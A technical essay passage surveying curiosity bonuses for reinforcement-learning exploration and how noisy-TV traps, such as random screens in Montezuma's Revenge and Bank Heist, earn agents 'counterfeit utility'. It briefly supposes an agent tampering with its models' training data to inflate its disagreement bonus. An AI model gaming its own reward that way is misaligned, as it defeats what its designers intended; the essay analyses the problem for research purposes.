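*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* measures an observation's novelty by how many steps the agent needs to reach it from observations it has already made. Changing the channel may show the agent a picture it has never seen, but reaching that picture takes only one step. The method keeps a memory of up to 200 past observations from the current episode, and a comparison network estimates whether the agent could get from each of them to the current observation within a few steps. The network learns from the agent's own record, using observations close together in time as examples of "near" and observations far apart as examples of "far".

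The bonus is α(β − *C*), where *C* is close to 1 if some of the remembered observations are near the current one and close to 0 if none are. The constants α and β set the size and offset of the bonus. *C* is the 90th percentile of the comparison network's estimates rather than the maximum, which limits the effect of the network's errors. If the bonus is high enough, the program adds the observation to the memory. It erases the memory when the episode ends, so it can earn the bonus for the same room again in the next episode, whereas RND's predictor keeps what it has learned.

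The researchers tested the method with a television that covered a quarter of the agent's view. In the mazes with a distant goal, the average task reward fell from 24.7 to 13.8 when the agent had a button that showed one of 3 animal pictures at random, to 10.2 with 10 pictures and to 7.4 with 30. The agent rewarded for prediction error scored between 3.8 and 4.9 in the same three conditions.

Only part of this loss comes from attraction to the pictures. Another agent received a bonus for the area it covered, calculated from its true position, which the television couldn't affect. Its score also fell, from 54.3 to about 36, perhaps because the screen hid part of the maze. But the reachability agent's score fell proportionally more, and the loss grew with the number of pictures. This suggests the comparison network did not fully learn that every picture is one step away from every other. When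 a button displayed random pixels, the reachability agent scored 11.3, better than with 30 animal pictures, even though the pixels never repeat. When the researchers trained the comparison network during exploration instead of beforehand, the order reversed, with 12.5 for the pixels and 16.8 for the animals. The tests did not include RND, so they can't show whether it resists noise better than reachability does.

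Later bonuses based on distance in time have also had mixed results. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) reports that its agent covered every state of a large grid that contained a noisy region. But Hou and colleagues found that another such bonus, tested on pairs of digit images, kept giving larger rewards for random transitions than for predictable ones.

### New pictures and new places

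Designers use RND to make an agent reach new places, but the bonus depends on whether the input looks new. A counterfeit here is an input that looks new but doesn't come from a new place, such as a random photograph on a television. The jumps over the skull are a milder case, because they involve no false picture and very little randomness. The agent produces a rare arrangement of familiar objects in a room it already knows. The measure can also miss a new place, since two different rooms that look the same count as one.

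Unlike prediction error, RND even lets an agent collect reward from predictable inputs, as long as they are varied. Suppose the agent had a delusion box and programmed it to show a different picture at every step according to a fixed rule. A surprise-seeker that knew the rule would get no reward from the box, but RND would still reward each picture until its predictor had generalised to the whole series.

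In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents trained on the old bonus moved between two rooms. Agents trained on the new bonus jumped over skulls instead, which was also a way of earning counterfeit utility. Because these were new agents trained on a different bonus, we can't tell from the change in behavior whether they wanted the bonus or acted from habit.

Giving RND the agent's position instead of its camera image brings the bonus closer to its purpose, but someone has to decide in advance what counts as a place. The position is also an observation, so if the position sensor drifted while the agent stood still, RND would reward the agent as if it had travelled.

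## Ensemble disagreement and noise estimates: discounting what cannot be learned

RND avoids the randomness in the next observation by not predicting that observation. An agent can instead keep its forward model and receive a bonus only for the part of the prediction error that more data would remove. Mavor-Parker and colleagues say that estimating this part directly is an unsolved problem for observations as large as images, so researchers estimate it indirectly.

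### Five forecasts of one coin

One indirect method comes from active learning, in which a program chooses the examples that a person should label. A technique from 1992 called query by committee trains several models and requests labels for the examples on which their answers differ most. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) applies the same idea to exploration. Its agent has five forward models with different random starting weights. Each model trains on its own random sample of the agent's experience, so it may see some transitions twice and others not at all. The bonus, called ensemble disagreement, is the variance of the five predictions.

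Suppose the models' early forecasts for the coin pixel are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. Their mean is 0.5. The squared distances from the mean are 0.09, 0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.09, so the variance is 0.04. The expected squared errors of the five forecasts average 0.29, which is 0.25 from the coin's randomness plus the variance of 0.04. The bonus is the variance, so it includes only the part of the error that comes from a lack of data. With more tosses, all five forecasts approach 0.5 and the bonus approaches zero, even though each forecast is still off by about 0.5 on every toss.

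If each model forecasts the share of white pixels in its sample, the variance after *n* tosses is about 0.25/*n*. Over a million tosses, the agent collects a total reward of less than 4, compared with about 250,000 under a prediction-error bonus.

The bonus has to be the variance of the models' forecasts, not of their squared errors. If the true value is 0.5, forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8 disagree but have the same squared error, 0.09, so the variance of the squared errors is zero. Pathak and colleagues found that a bonus based on the variance of the errors did much worse on Atari games, which they attribute to agents that stopped exploring too early.

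### Disagreement in front of a television

In their simplest test with noise, Pathak and colleagues used pictures of handwritten digits. A picture of a 0 always led to another 0, while a picture of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. After training, a prediction-error bonus was still higher for the 1s, but ensemble disagreement had fallen almost to zero for both.

They then used the maze with the remote-controlled television that Burda and colleagues had designed. Agents rewarded for disagreement learned to reach the goal about as well as agents rewarded for prediction error when there was no television, and better when there was one. Disagreement also did better in Atari games that, half of the time, repeated the agent's previous action instead of executing the one it chose. In *Pong*, disagreement started slightly more slowly than prediction error but ended with a higher score.

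*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, the final version of the paper by Mavor-Parker and colleagues, later tested ensembles against the televisions that had trapped RND. The ensemble explored well in the MiniGrid rooms, but a button that showed random photographs trapped it in *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*. In *Super Mario Bros.*, random pixels harmed it considerably more than photographs did. The researchers ran the ensembles in these games with default settings but selected settings for their own method, so part of the performance gap between the two methods may come from tuning.

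They suspect the same cause as for RND, too many new states in the trap, but say that the question needs more study. The way networks train may contribute. In the background example, each round of training moved the forecast halfway to the observed value. A model trained this way on the coin never settles, because every toss moves its forecast towards 0 or 1. The variance across many such models, trained on different tosses, stays at about 0.083, twice the 0.04 that represented ignorance earlier. If each toss moves the forecast only one per cent of the way, the variance falls to about 0.0013 per pixel, but a screen of 84 by 84 random pixels would still give a total bonus of about 9. Smaller steps would reduce this further but would also slow learning about new rooms.

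### Planning to find disagreement

A prediction-error bonus requires the real next observation, but the variance of the forecasts depends only on the current observation, the action and the models. A program can therefore compute a variance-based bonus for an action before the agent takes it.

Pathak and colleagues use this to train the policy directly. The program calculates how a small change in the action would change the variance and adjusts the policy accordingly, without waiting to see which actions bring a reward. They tested this on a robot arm that could push or grasp objects on a table. After 700 training interactions, the arm touched objects it had never seen before in about 67 per cent of its attempts, compared with 17 per cent for random actions and 1 per cent for a policy trained by trial and error on prediction error. The comparison changed both the bonus and the training method,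 so it can't isolate the effect of the disagreement bonus.

Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2018), in *Model-Based Active Exploration*, go further with an agent, MAX, that plans whole sequences of actions. They call ordinary curiosity reactive. A reactive agent comes across something new by accident, receives a bonus and learns to go back, but by then its models may already have learned what was there, in which case it has to unlearn the habit. MAX uses its ensemble as a simulator. At each imagined step, it picks one model at random to supply the next state, and it searches for the actions that lead to the most disagreement among the models. After it acts, it trains the models on the result and plans again.

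MAX's models forecast probabilities instead of single values. MAX measures their disagreement as the entropy of the average forecast minus the average entropy of the separate forecasts. For the five early forecasts of the coin, the average forecast has an entropy of 1 bit and the separate forecasts average 0.88 bits, so the disagreement is 0.12 bits. Once all five models forecast 0.5, both entropies are 1 bit and the disagreement is zero. With an ideal set of weighted models, this difference is exactly the expected information gain, but an ensemble of a few networks only approximates it.

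The main test used a chain of 50 states. The agent could move left or right, and in about half of the states the effects of the two actions were swapped. MAX tried every transition within about 15 episodes, while two reactive methods had tried 40 per cent after 60 episodes. Those methods also had to collect task reward, whereas MAX only had to explore. A simulated four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze allowed a fairer comparison, because one of the reactive agents there used the same measure of disagreement as MAX. MAX reached the far end after 12,000 steps, when the reactive agents were about halfway.

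Shyam and colleagues also turned the leftmost state of the chain into a random trap. MAX explored more slowly but still completed the chain, so in this small environment, planning to seek disagreement did not keep the agent at the source of noise.

*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to camera images. Its agent, Plan2Explore, learns a world model that condenses each image into a short description and predicts how that description will change. Five small networks forecast the features of the next image, and the agent trains its exploration policy entirely on imagined sequences, to seek out situations where these forecasts differ. The agent explored without any task reward. The researchers then gave it a reward function for a task, such as running or standing, and it learned a policy for that task inside its world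 model. Across 20 control tasks, it performed almost as well as an agent that had received the task reward from the start. This is good evidence that disagreement leads an agent to useful knowledge, but the tasks did not test resistance to noise.

MAX also comes closer than earlier curious agents to the agent in Omohundro's argument, because it compares possible futures before it acts. If new data made its models' predictions about a television agree, its next plan could lead elsewhere without any practice at leaving. Plan2Explore would first have to change its trained policy through further imagined practice.

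### Agreement without knowledge

The ensemble can also give a low bonus when there is still something to learn. If all five models forecast 0.9 for the coin, their disagreement is zero, so the bonus gives the agent no reason to collect the experience that would correct them. Different starting weights and samples make such a shared error less likely, but Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022) note in *Curiosity in Hindsight* that in practice the models often converge too early on the same outputs.

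Models can also share a limitation. Pathak and colleagues give the example of a robot playing with a set of keys. Each key's movement is extremely hard to predict, though not random, so a robot rewarded for prediction error might never put the keys down. Five small networks would presumably settle on similar average forecasts, and a robot rewarded for their disagreement would move on. That is sensible if the keys are beyond its models, but too soon if longer training would have revealed a pattern, and the bonus is the same in both cases.

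Differences in noise between places can also mislead an agent. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers bonuses based on the total variance or entropy of a forecast, which includes both noise and disagreement. For example, an unfamiliar room might have a disagreement of 0.04 and a familiar one none. If both have a noise variance of 0.25, the totals are 0.29 and 0.25, and the agent correctly prefers the unfamiliar room. But if the unfamiliar room has a noise variance of only 0.01, its total is 0.05, and the agent chooses the familiar room for its noise. Expected information gain still identifies what the agent doesn't know in such cases.

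Using only the variance of the models' average forecasts, as Plan2Explore does, removes this error. Sekar and colleagues say that their measure is still usable when noise varies from place to place, and that it then captures the information gained about the average outcome. However, it doesn't account for how much noise slows learning. If the noise and the forecasts both follow bell curves, one observation provides ½ log₂(1 + *v*/*s*) bits, where *v* is the disagreement and *s* is the noise variance. With a disagreement of 0.04, that is 1.16 bits where the noise variance is 0.01 and 0.11 bits where it is 0.25. The bonus is 0.04 in both places, so the agent has no reason to prefer the place where it would learn about ten times as much.

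The scale of the bonus also matters. *InDRiVE* (2025) uses disagreement to explore driving without a task reward, and compares it with ICM and RND using the same world model and stored experience. Its code subtracts a running mean from the bonus and divides the result by a running standard deviation. This keeps the three methods comparable, but it could magnify small remaining disagreements when nearly everything is familiar. If disagreement averages 0.0001 with a standard deviation of 0.0001, a television that produces a disagreement of 0.0004 would give a normalised bonus of 3, although the agent has almost nothing left to learn from it.

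### Subtracting the predicted noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues use one forward model with two outputs instead of an ensemble. One output forecasts the next observation, and the other forecasts how far off that forecast will be because of noise. The bonus of their aleatoric mapping agent, or AMA, is

squared error − η × predicted noise variance,

where η sets how much of the noise to subtract. To learn both outputs together, the program minimises

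squared error / *s* + λ log *s*,

where *s* is the predicted variance. A large *s* reduces the first term, so the network benefits from predicting noise wherever its errors stay high. The second term stops it from predicting noise everywhere. If the average squared error is *e*, the minimum lies at *s* = *e*/λ. With η and λ both equal to 1, the predicted variance for the coin pixel is 0.25, and the bonus is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

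More generally, a source of pure noise gives an average bonus of *e*(1 − η/λ), so the agent should avoid noise when η is larger than λ and seek it when η is smaller. This formula can be compared with the results Mavor-Parker and colleagues report for different settings. Their scores are the furthest distance travelled in *Super Mario Bros.* and the number of new states visited in MiniGrid.

| Environment | η | λ | Average bonus for pure noise, by the formula | Score without television | Score with television |
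|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 2 | 0.1 | −19*e* | 598 | 641 |
| Mario | 2 | 1 | −*e* | 616 | 715 |
| Mario | 1 | 1 | 0 | 725 | 814 |
| Mario | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5*e* | 568 | 516 |
| Mario | 2 | 10 | 0.8*e* | 1,092 | 451 |
| MiniGrid | 1 | 0.1 | −9*e* | 100 | 92 |
| MiniGrid | 1 | 1 | 0 | 85 | 5 |
| MiniGrid | 1 | 10 | 0.9*e* | 44 | 3 |

In *Super Mario Bros.*, the television reduced the distance only at the two settings where the formula predicts a positive bonus for noise. λ = 10 produced the longest distance without a television and the shortest with one, so a designer who tuned the agent without the television could choose the setting that noise would harm most.

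MiniGrid doesn't fit the formula as well. At η = λ = 1, noise should earn no bonus on average, but the television reduced the number of new states from 85 to 5. Mavor-Parker and colleagues attribute this to MiniGrid's sparse observations, which they say make the network tend not to predict noise unless λ is low. They also limit the bonus to between 0 and 1, which may have contributed. If the squared error of a noisy observation is 0.1 half the time and 0.4 the other half, subtracting the average of 0.25 gives −0.15 and 0.15, which cancel out. Setting negative values to zero raises the average bonus to 0.075, so the agent is rewarded for watching noise.

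With suitable settings, AMA explored the MiniGrid rooms almost equally well with and without the television. In the two games, it did far better than the other methods with the television present. In *Super Mario Bros.*, it was the only method that did not fail badly when the television showed random pixels.

AMA can also mistake ignorance for noise. A lamp might flash in a complicated but fixed pattern and be on half the time. The network has to learn the whole pattern to predict the lamp, but only one number, 0.25, to predict its own error. It will probably learn the number first. The bonus then disappears, and the agent leaves before it has seen enough of the pattern. An ensemble might do better if its models had begun to learn different parts of the pattern, because their forecasts would differ. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a clean separation of noise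 from ignorance, and that noise estimates may be unreliable in unfamiliar places, which is where an explorer depends on them most.

### The natural trap in *Bank Heist*

Researchers had to add most of these televisions, but the unmodified Atari game *Bank Heist* already contains noise. The player drives through four mazes, robbing banks and avoiding the police. Whenever the car moves to another maze, the banks appear in new random places. The car can also drop dynamite, and the ICM agent couldn't predict when it would explode.

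Mavor-Parker and colleagues noticed the trap in a video of an ICM agent that repeatedly entered and left the mazes while dropping dynamite. In their own runs, which didn't use the game score as a reward, an agent with ICM's features explored at first, then fell into the same routine. Adding AMA's noise estimate to the same features prevented this. Most of the other methods also avoided the trap, but they didn't explore particularly well.

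A version of AMA that predicted pixels explored differently. It robbed no banks, so the police didn't chase it and it could drive for a very long time. Two of its five runs covered the maze extremely well, two did well, and in the fifth the agent stopped exploring. Avoiding the banks is a success if measured by how much of the maze the car covers, but a complete failure by the aim of the game. Subtracting the noise ended one unwanted routine but did not give the agent the designers' goal.

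### Explaining an outcome afterwards

Jarrett and colleagues take a different approach, which they explain with a bet on a hidden die. A gambler bets on a six and learns only that the bet lost. The gambler couldn't have predicted this, but can now infer that the die showed a number from one to five, which explains the loss under the rules. Someone who didn't know the rules couldn't explain the loss this way and would learn from further bets. So the bonus should depend on how well the agent can explain an outcome afterwards, not on how well it could predict it.

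Their program does this with a hindsight variable, a list of numbers that stands for the random part of the outcome. After each step, a network called the generator produces this list from the old state, the action and the new state. Another network then reconstructs the new state from the old state, the action and the list. The reconstruction error is the main part of the bonus. For the coin pixel, the list only has to record how the coin landed for the error to fall to zero.

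The generator could copy the entire new state into the list, which would make reconstruction perfect everywhere and leave the agent no reason to explore. To prevent this, a critic network checks whether the list contains information about the old state or the action. If it does, the program adds a penalty to the training error and the same amount to the bonus. Jarrett and colleagues prove that, with a suitable balance between the two terms, the bonus is never smaller than the divergence between the real world and the agent's model of it. They also prove that the bonus falls to zero if the networks can represent the correct solution and training finds it.

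They added the method to BYOL-Explore, an existing agent with a prediction-error bonus, and compared the two versions in a maze. The agent saw only the 25 squares around it and had to pass four blocks. In different tests, the blocks moved at random, random pixels covered a quarter of the images, or the agent could trigger random pixels by doing nothing. In the last test, the original agent repeatedly chose to do nothing. The hindsight agent explored as well in all three tests as it did without noise. RND coped with the moving blocks but did worse with the random pixels, especially when the agent could trigger them.

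In *Bank Heist*, the hindsight agent scored far higher than the original. In *Montezuma's Revenge* with randomly repeated actions, the original agent made almost no progress on curiosity alone, while the hindsight agent found most of the rooms. It still found about 25 per cent fewer rooms than it did in the ordinary game, and its average score was about 75 per cent lower. Jarrett and colleagues explain that randomness also makes the game harder to survive, and that a better bonus can't change this. Most of these experiments used three runs, and a broader comparison on ten games used only one run per game.

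The hindsight variable can contain too little or too much. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the reconstruction error became very small but did not reach zero, so some noise still counted towards the bonus. If the variable contains too much, it hides things the agent could learn. Much of what happens in a room depends on which room it is, so even a slight leak of the room's identity into the variable could make large parts of the future look explained. The penalty for such leaks depends on the critic, and a weak critic would miss them. The critic would probably also miss a pixel that follows the digits of pi. The generator could record each digit as if it were chance, and the bonus would disappear even though a better model might have learned the rule.

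### What keeps the models apart

When the bonus is ensemble disagreement, counterfeit utility is anything that keeps the models' predictions different without making them more accurate. A coin flipped repeatedly does this only briefly if the models average their past observations. A screen of noise can do it for much longer if each new image changes the models' predictions in different ways, and the random photographs in the two games may have had this effect. Disagreement caused by too little data about a room is not counterfeit, because the agent's visits make the predictions more accurate.

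An agent that plans can also find counterfeit utility inside its own models. The ensemble may disagree about a place the agent can imagine but never reach, such as the far side of a wall that the world model wrongly treats as passable. Trying to get there should teach the models about the wall. But if they keep making the same mistake, the disagreement remains because no data ever comes from the other side, so the agent has a reason to try again. Shyam and colleagues chose their method for training policies partly because it makes model errors like this harder to exploit.

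The agent could counterfeit the bonus most directly by tampering with the training data. For example, a switch might show two of its five models a recording in which the coin pixel is always black, and the other three one in which it is always white. Their forecasts would become 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, with a variance of 0.24. With a discount factor of 0.99, the return would be 24, almost the 25 that a prediction-error bonus gives for watching the coin forever. An agent that wanted only the bonus would use this switch, just as it would sabotage a single forward model, while an agent that wanted knowledge would do neither.

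## Bayesian surprise and learning progress: rewarding what is learned

Ensemble disagreement estimates how much an agent could learn from an action. Other bonuses are calculated after the observation and measure what the agent learned from it, either by how far its beliefs moved or by how much its predictions improved. Under both measures, pure noise should earn no bonus once the agent knows the probabilities of the outcomes.

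In *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, Itti and Baldi use Bayesian surprise to predict where people look. They measure it in "wows", and one wow corresponds to a doubling in the strength of a belief.

An observation can be rare without causing any surprise of this kind. If an observer has two hypotheses and both give an observation a one-in-a-million chance, seeing it does not change the observer's belief in either. Modirshanechi et al. (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, therefore distinguish surprise about a wrong prediction from surprise about a changed belief. *Novelty or Surprise?* repeats the two-hypothesis example, but expresses doubt that Itti and Baldi's definition is the only or the best Bayesian account of surprise.

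### Television snow

Itti and Baldi illustrate the difference with a television that shows snow, the random flicker of a set without a signal. Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues (2016) retell the example in *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing*. A viewer turns on the set expecting a news channel and sees snow. The first frame greatly changes the viewer's beliefs because it points to a fault. Later frames barely change them, although their pixels are unpredictable.

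If the viewer had thought there was a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fault, becoming certain of it produces about 10 wows of Bayesian surprise, and the snow after that produces none. Each frame of snow, with 84 by 84 black or white pixels, still has a surprisal of 7,056 bits.

Snow produces little or no Bayesian surprise only when the viewer's beliefs concern something that lasts longer than a frame. Zarcone and colleagues mention a finding from language research that the surprisal of a word equals the divergence between the listener's beliefs about the whole utterance before and after hearing it. Likewise, if the viewer's hypotheses were the possible pictures on the screen rather than the possible states of the set, each new frame would move the viewer's beliefs by 7,056 bits.

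To test the measure on people, Itti and Baldi recorded the eye movements of eight viewers watching clips of street scenes, video games and television broadcasts. A program calculated the surprise at each place in the image from 72 simple detectors of features such as colour, orientation and motion. Of 10,192 rapid eye movements, 72 per cent went to places more surprising than average. When all four viewers of a clip looked at the same place, the figure was 84 per cent. Surprise predicted gaze nearly 20 per cent better than the next best of six measures, which detected features that stood out.

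In a later study, Baldi and Itti report that surprise scored 0.7 at predicting where people look, while a simple measure of contrast scored 0.6. Chance is 0.5, and one person's gaze predicts another's with a score of 0.8. These are good results for such a crude model of vision, but they concern where people look within a clip, not whether they would keep watching a worthless one. When people could choose how long to stay among random images, novelty described their behaviour better than information gain.

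### Changes in a network's weights

An agent that learns with neural networks can't list its hypotheses and update each one. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, approximate the update with a Bayesian neural network, which stores a mean and a standard deviation for each of its weights instead of a single number. The standard deviation shows how unsure the network is about the weight. The bonus is

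η × KL[*q*(θ; φ′) ‖ *q*(θ; φ)],

where *q* is the distribution over the weights θ, φ and φ′ are its means and standard deviations before and after learning from the new observation, KL is the divergence of the first distribution from the second, and η sets the size of the bonus. For one weight whose standard deviation σ stays the same, the divergence is the squared shift of the mean divided by 2σ². A shift of 0.1 counts for 0.02 if σ is 0.5 and for 0.5 if σ is 0.1, so the agent gets more for revising a weight it was sure about.

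This bonus should fade for a coin, though never quite to zero, because each toss refines the agent's estimate of the odds a little less than the one before. An agent that starts with no idea of the odds can expect to gain about nine bits of information about them from a million tosses. If the coin is fair, the total surprisal of those tosses is a million bits.

To calculate the bonus, the program works out how one training step on the new observation would change the weights, rewards the agent for that change and then restores the old weights. The actual training happens at intervals, on samples from the agent's stored experience. An agent could therefore see the same new fact a hundred times between two rounds of training and receive the full bonus each time.

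Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on simulated control tasks that gave a reward only on success, such as driving a car out of a valley. VIME reached the goal in most cases, while random movements and a prediction-error bonus did poorly. None of these tasks contained a television. Another group ran the first test of VIME with one, while comparing VIME with a method that needs less computation.

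### Changes in a compact state

Mazzaglia, Catal and colleagues (2021), in *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise*, measure the change in a short code, *z*, that describes the next state. One network forecasts the code from the current state *s* and the action *a*. A second network infers the code after also seeing the next state *s′*. Both give a range of possible codes, and the bonus is the divergence between the two:

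KL[*q*(*z* | *s*, *a*, *s′*) ‖ *p*(*z* | *s*, *a*)].

This takes much less computation than VIME's bonus, since it needs no trial update of the weights. But the beliefs it measures are about the next state, which includes any random outcome that has just occurred. If the code records how the coin landed, the forecast is evenly split before each toss and certain afterwards. The bonus is then one bit per toss forever, the same as the coin's surprisal.

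Whether the code records the coin depends on training, which rewards accurate reconstruction of the next state and subtracts a penalty of β times the divergence. If the reconstruction error for the coin pixel is half the squared error, recording the toss reduces that error by 0.125 and adds a penalty of 0.69β. When β is 1, the best code leaves the coin out, and the bonus is zero. When β is 0.1, the best code records nearly all of the toss, and the agent receives a bonus of about 0.65 each time, close to the full surprisal of 0.69. The agent's resistance to noise therefore depends on a setting that the designer may have chosen for other reasons.

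Mazzaglia and colleagues write the bonus as a surprisal-like term minus the entropy of *q*, and suggest that subtracting the entropy steers the agent away from random states. But this entropy is the uncertainty that remains after the agent has seen the outcome. If the code fully records a coin flip, no uncertainty remains and the formula subtracts nothing.

Even so, the method did well in their tests. In a version of Pathak and colleagues' digits task, latent Bayesian surprise and ensemble disagreement eventually gave nearly equal bonuses for the predictable and the random transition, while ICM and RND still gave a larger bonus for the random one. Mazzaglia and colleagues then added a remote control to the simulated car in a valley. Pressing it changed one number at random and froze the car for that step.

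Hou and colleagues compared RND with learning progress in a car test with nearly the same design. The table gives the percentage of 100 combinations of position and speed that the agents visited.

| Bonus | Mazzaglia and colleagues: quiet | With noise | Hou and colleagues: quiet | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Bayesian surprise | 91.8 | 82.4 | – | – |
| Learning progress | – | – | 76.5 | 67.0 |
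| VIME | 89.6 | 69.4 | – | – |
| Ensemble disagreement | 90.9 | 68.8 | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| ICM | 91.8 | 28.8 | 90.9 | 12.8 |
| RND | 67.4 | 30.8 | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| None (random actions) | 15.0 | 11.5 | – | – |

The agent in the last row acts at random and has no interest in noise, yet its coverage fell by 23 per cent, presumably because the car stood still whenever the agent pressed the remote. VIME and disagreement lost about the same proportion of their coverage in that experiment, so wasted steps could account for their losses. ICM lost 69 per cent, which is hard to explain without attraction to the noise.

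In a second version, the car kept rolling while the agent used the remote. Latent Bayesian surprise then covered 87.0 per cent and VIME 84.1 per cent, a difference of only 2.9 percentage points.

### An agent caught by moving walls

A bonus of almost the same form failed in *From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025), which compared information gain with two other intrinsic rewards, novelty and empowerment, in small worlds made of tiles. The first agent counted how often each action had led from one place to another. Its world contained walls, deadly lava, and ice on which the agent could not control where it ended up.

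Over 10,000 steps, the agent that sought information gain discovered more of this world than any other agent. It also died often, because it kept trying to predict the ice and slid into the lava. The agent rewarded for empowerment never left its starting state. The agent rewarded for the sum of the two made more discoveries per death, since it still explored but learned to avoid places it couldn't control.

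Mantiuk and colleagues conclude that information gain often confuses epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty in practice, but this seems too strong for the counting agent. Its bonus was the expected change in its own forecast. If a slip has two equally likely results, this change is about 84 times smaller after 100 slips than after 10. The agent could learn the real odds of each result on the ice, though learning them was dangerous. A designer might well object to the deaths, but the agent was gaining the knowledge that its bonus measured.

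The second agent provides better evidence of confusion. It used Dreamer, a program that learns a compact model of the world from images. Its bonus was the divergence between the state it had forecast and the state it inferred after an observation. Mantiuk and colleagues trained it on intrinsic rewards in four kinds of world, each either harmful or harmless and either deterministic or random. They then gave it a task in new worlds of the same kind.

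Information gain worked very well in the deterministic worlds but had trouble in the random ones. In the harmless random world, walls moved unpredictably. The agent stayed near its starting corner, fixated on the walls, and rarely reached the goal during training, although its observations varied a lot. Empowerment did better in the random worlds.

The television snow suggests why. Dreamer's compact state has to include the walls' current positions to predict the next image well, so every random move changes the agent's belief about the layout. The new belief is correct only until the next move, and the agent learns nothing more about how walls behave. Dreamer's bonus counts these temporary updates together with learning about lasting rules. An ideal information-seeker earns its bonus for ruling out candidate environments, so it would get no further bonus from the walls once it knew the odds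 of each move.

This would also explain why the car in the valley gave a different result. Its television was a single number with no effect on anything else, so a code could omit it and lose little. The moving walls, by contrast, filled the agent's view and blocked its way. If this explanation is right, the approximation is least reliable where the random part of the world also matters to the agent.

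### From compression to learning progress

Beliefs can change without getting better. Learning progress avoids this by measuring whether the agent's model has improved at its job. Houthooft and colleagues describe an early version, compression progress, which Schmidhuber set out in 2007. A model that predicts its data well can also store them in fewer bits. The reward is the number of bits saved when the new model replaces the old one:

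*C*(history; old model) − *C*(history; new model),

where *C* is the length of the agent's compressed record. A record of 1,000 fair coin tosses takes about 1,000 bits under any model, so it offers no reward. A record of a pixel that alternates between black and white also takes 1,000 bits at first, but only a few once the agent has found the pattern.

Houthooft and colleagues show that if the agent's beliefs are the exact posterior given its data, compression progress equals Bayesian surprise with the old and new beliefs swapped in the divergence. They tried both versions in VIME and found no significant difference.

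Hou and colleagues' learning-progress monitoring, or LPM, works with prediction errors instead of compressed records. The program updates its forward model at regular intervals. A second network, the error model, learns from a queue of about 100 recent errors to estimate how wrong the forward model was before its last update, given the same observation and action. The bonus is

expected log error before the update − log error now,

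where the error is the mean squared error over the whole observation. If it falls from 0.25 to 0.125, the bonus is the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.69. For the coin pixel, the error is 0.25 before and after, so the bonus is zero. If the predictions get worse, the bonus is negative.

Because of the logarithm, the agent gets the same bonus for reducing an error from 0.0002 to 0.0001 as for reducing one from 0.25 to 0.125. The error on the white pixel from the two-pixel screen fell to a quarter of its previous value with each round of training, so on its own that pixel would give a bonus of 1.39 after every round, however small the error had become. Under a prediction-error bonus, the same pixel gave one third in total. Real networks stop improving at some point, and any noise elsewhere in the image keeps the average error above zero, which limits the total bonus. With the coin pixel included,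 learning the white pixel perfectly would halve the average error and give a total bonus of 0.69.

Hou and colleagues support the design with a theorem. Under its assumptions, the bonus is at least a fixed fraction of the information gain, and it is zero when the information gain is zero. The fraction sets only a lower limit, so the theorem doesn't exclude a large bonus for very little information. The theorem also uses the old error averaged over all the models the agent considered possible, while the program uses the average of one model's recent errors.

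A simpler design would keep a copy of the old forward model and run both versions on the new observation. Hou and colleagues argue against this design with a second theorem, in which its bonus can be negative even though the agent has gained information. Their proof requires an old model that fits the data better than the new one. This is impossible if the new model is the best possible fit, which they say they use in practice, so the objection applies only when training has stopped short of the best fit.

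### Learning progress in front of televisions

On a version of the digits task, LPM's bonuses for the random and the predictable transition both fell to zero after about 150 training steps. With Mavor-Parker and colleagues' method, which subtracts the predicted noise, this took about 400 steps, and the random transition earned a larger bonus before then. An agent using that method would have spent some time watching the television before losing interest.

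Hou and colleagues also built a three-dimensional maze of three rooms with 2,176 places to visit. LPM visited 1,434 of them when one wall displayed random pixels and 1,340 when standing idle produced a random photograph, more than any other method in both cases. In the maze without noise, its reported averages imply that it visited about 1,269 places, just below the 1,276 for a bonus based on distance in time. LPM therefore visited more places with a noisy wall than without one. The method gives no reason to expect this, and with ten runs, chance may explain much of the difference.

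In the car task without noise, four of the six other methods explored more than LPM did. LPM explored the most when the remote control was present, but its results varied so much over five runs that its lead over ensemble disagreement is uncertain. Still, the noise seems to have reduced LPM's exploration less than that of the other methods.

In the Atari tests, agents had two extra idle actions, which in the noisy version replaced the image with a random photograph. LPM had the best score in four of six comparisons. With noise, its score fell by 3.9 per cent in *Space Invaders* and 4.7 per cent in *Up 'n Down*, and rose by 0.3 per cent in *Ms. Pac-Man*. The strongest rival in the quiet version of *Space Invaders* scored zero in the noisy one. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, LPM's bonus behaved as a bonus for learning should: it declined as the agent ran out of places to explore, then jumped when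 the agent entered a new region after about 20 million steps.

### Progress that is worth nothing

The televisions in these tests all showed material that no model could learn. A harder test would use a television that shows something learnable but useless, such as a repeating pattern of ten black or white flashes that changes every day. The agent can learn each pattern completely, so both Bayesian surprise and learning progress would reward it for watching each new one. An ideal information-seeker would gain ten bits a day from this screen.

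Whether that is counterfeit utility depends on what the designer wanted. It isn't if the bonus was meant to measure learning, but it is if learning was a stand-in for progress at a task, because the patterns are then as worthless as noise. No estimate of uncertainty can correct this, because the agent isn't wrong about what it has learned. The counting agent on the ice comes closest to demonstrating the problem, since it risked its life to learn odds it could have avoided needing to know.

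Pseudorandom sequences cause a different difficulty. A simple program can turn a secret number into a long series of digits that looks like noise to anyone who doesn't know the number. While the agent searches for the number, its predictions don't improve, so its learning progress is zero. It would abandon the sequence as readily as a series of coin flips, even if it were close to finding the number.

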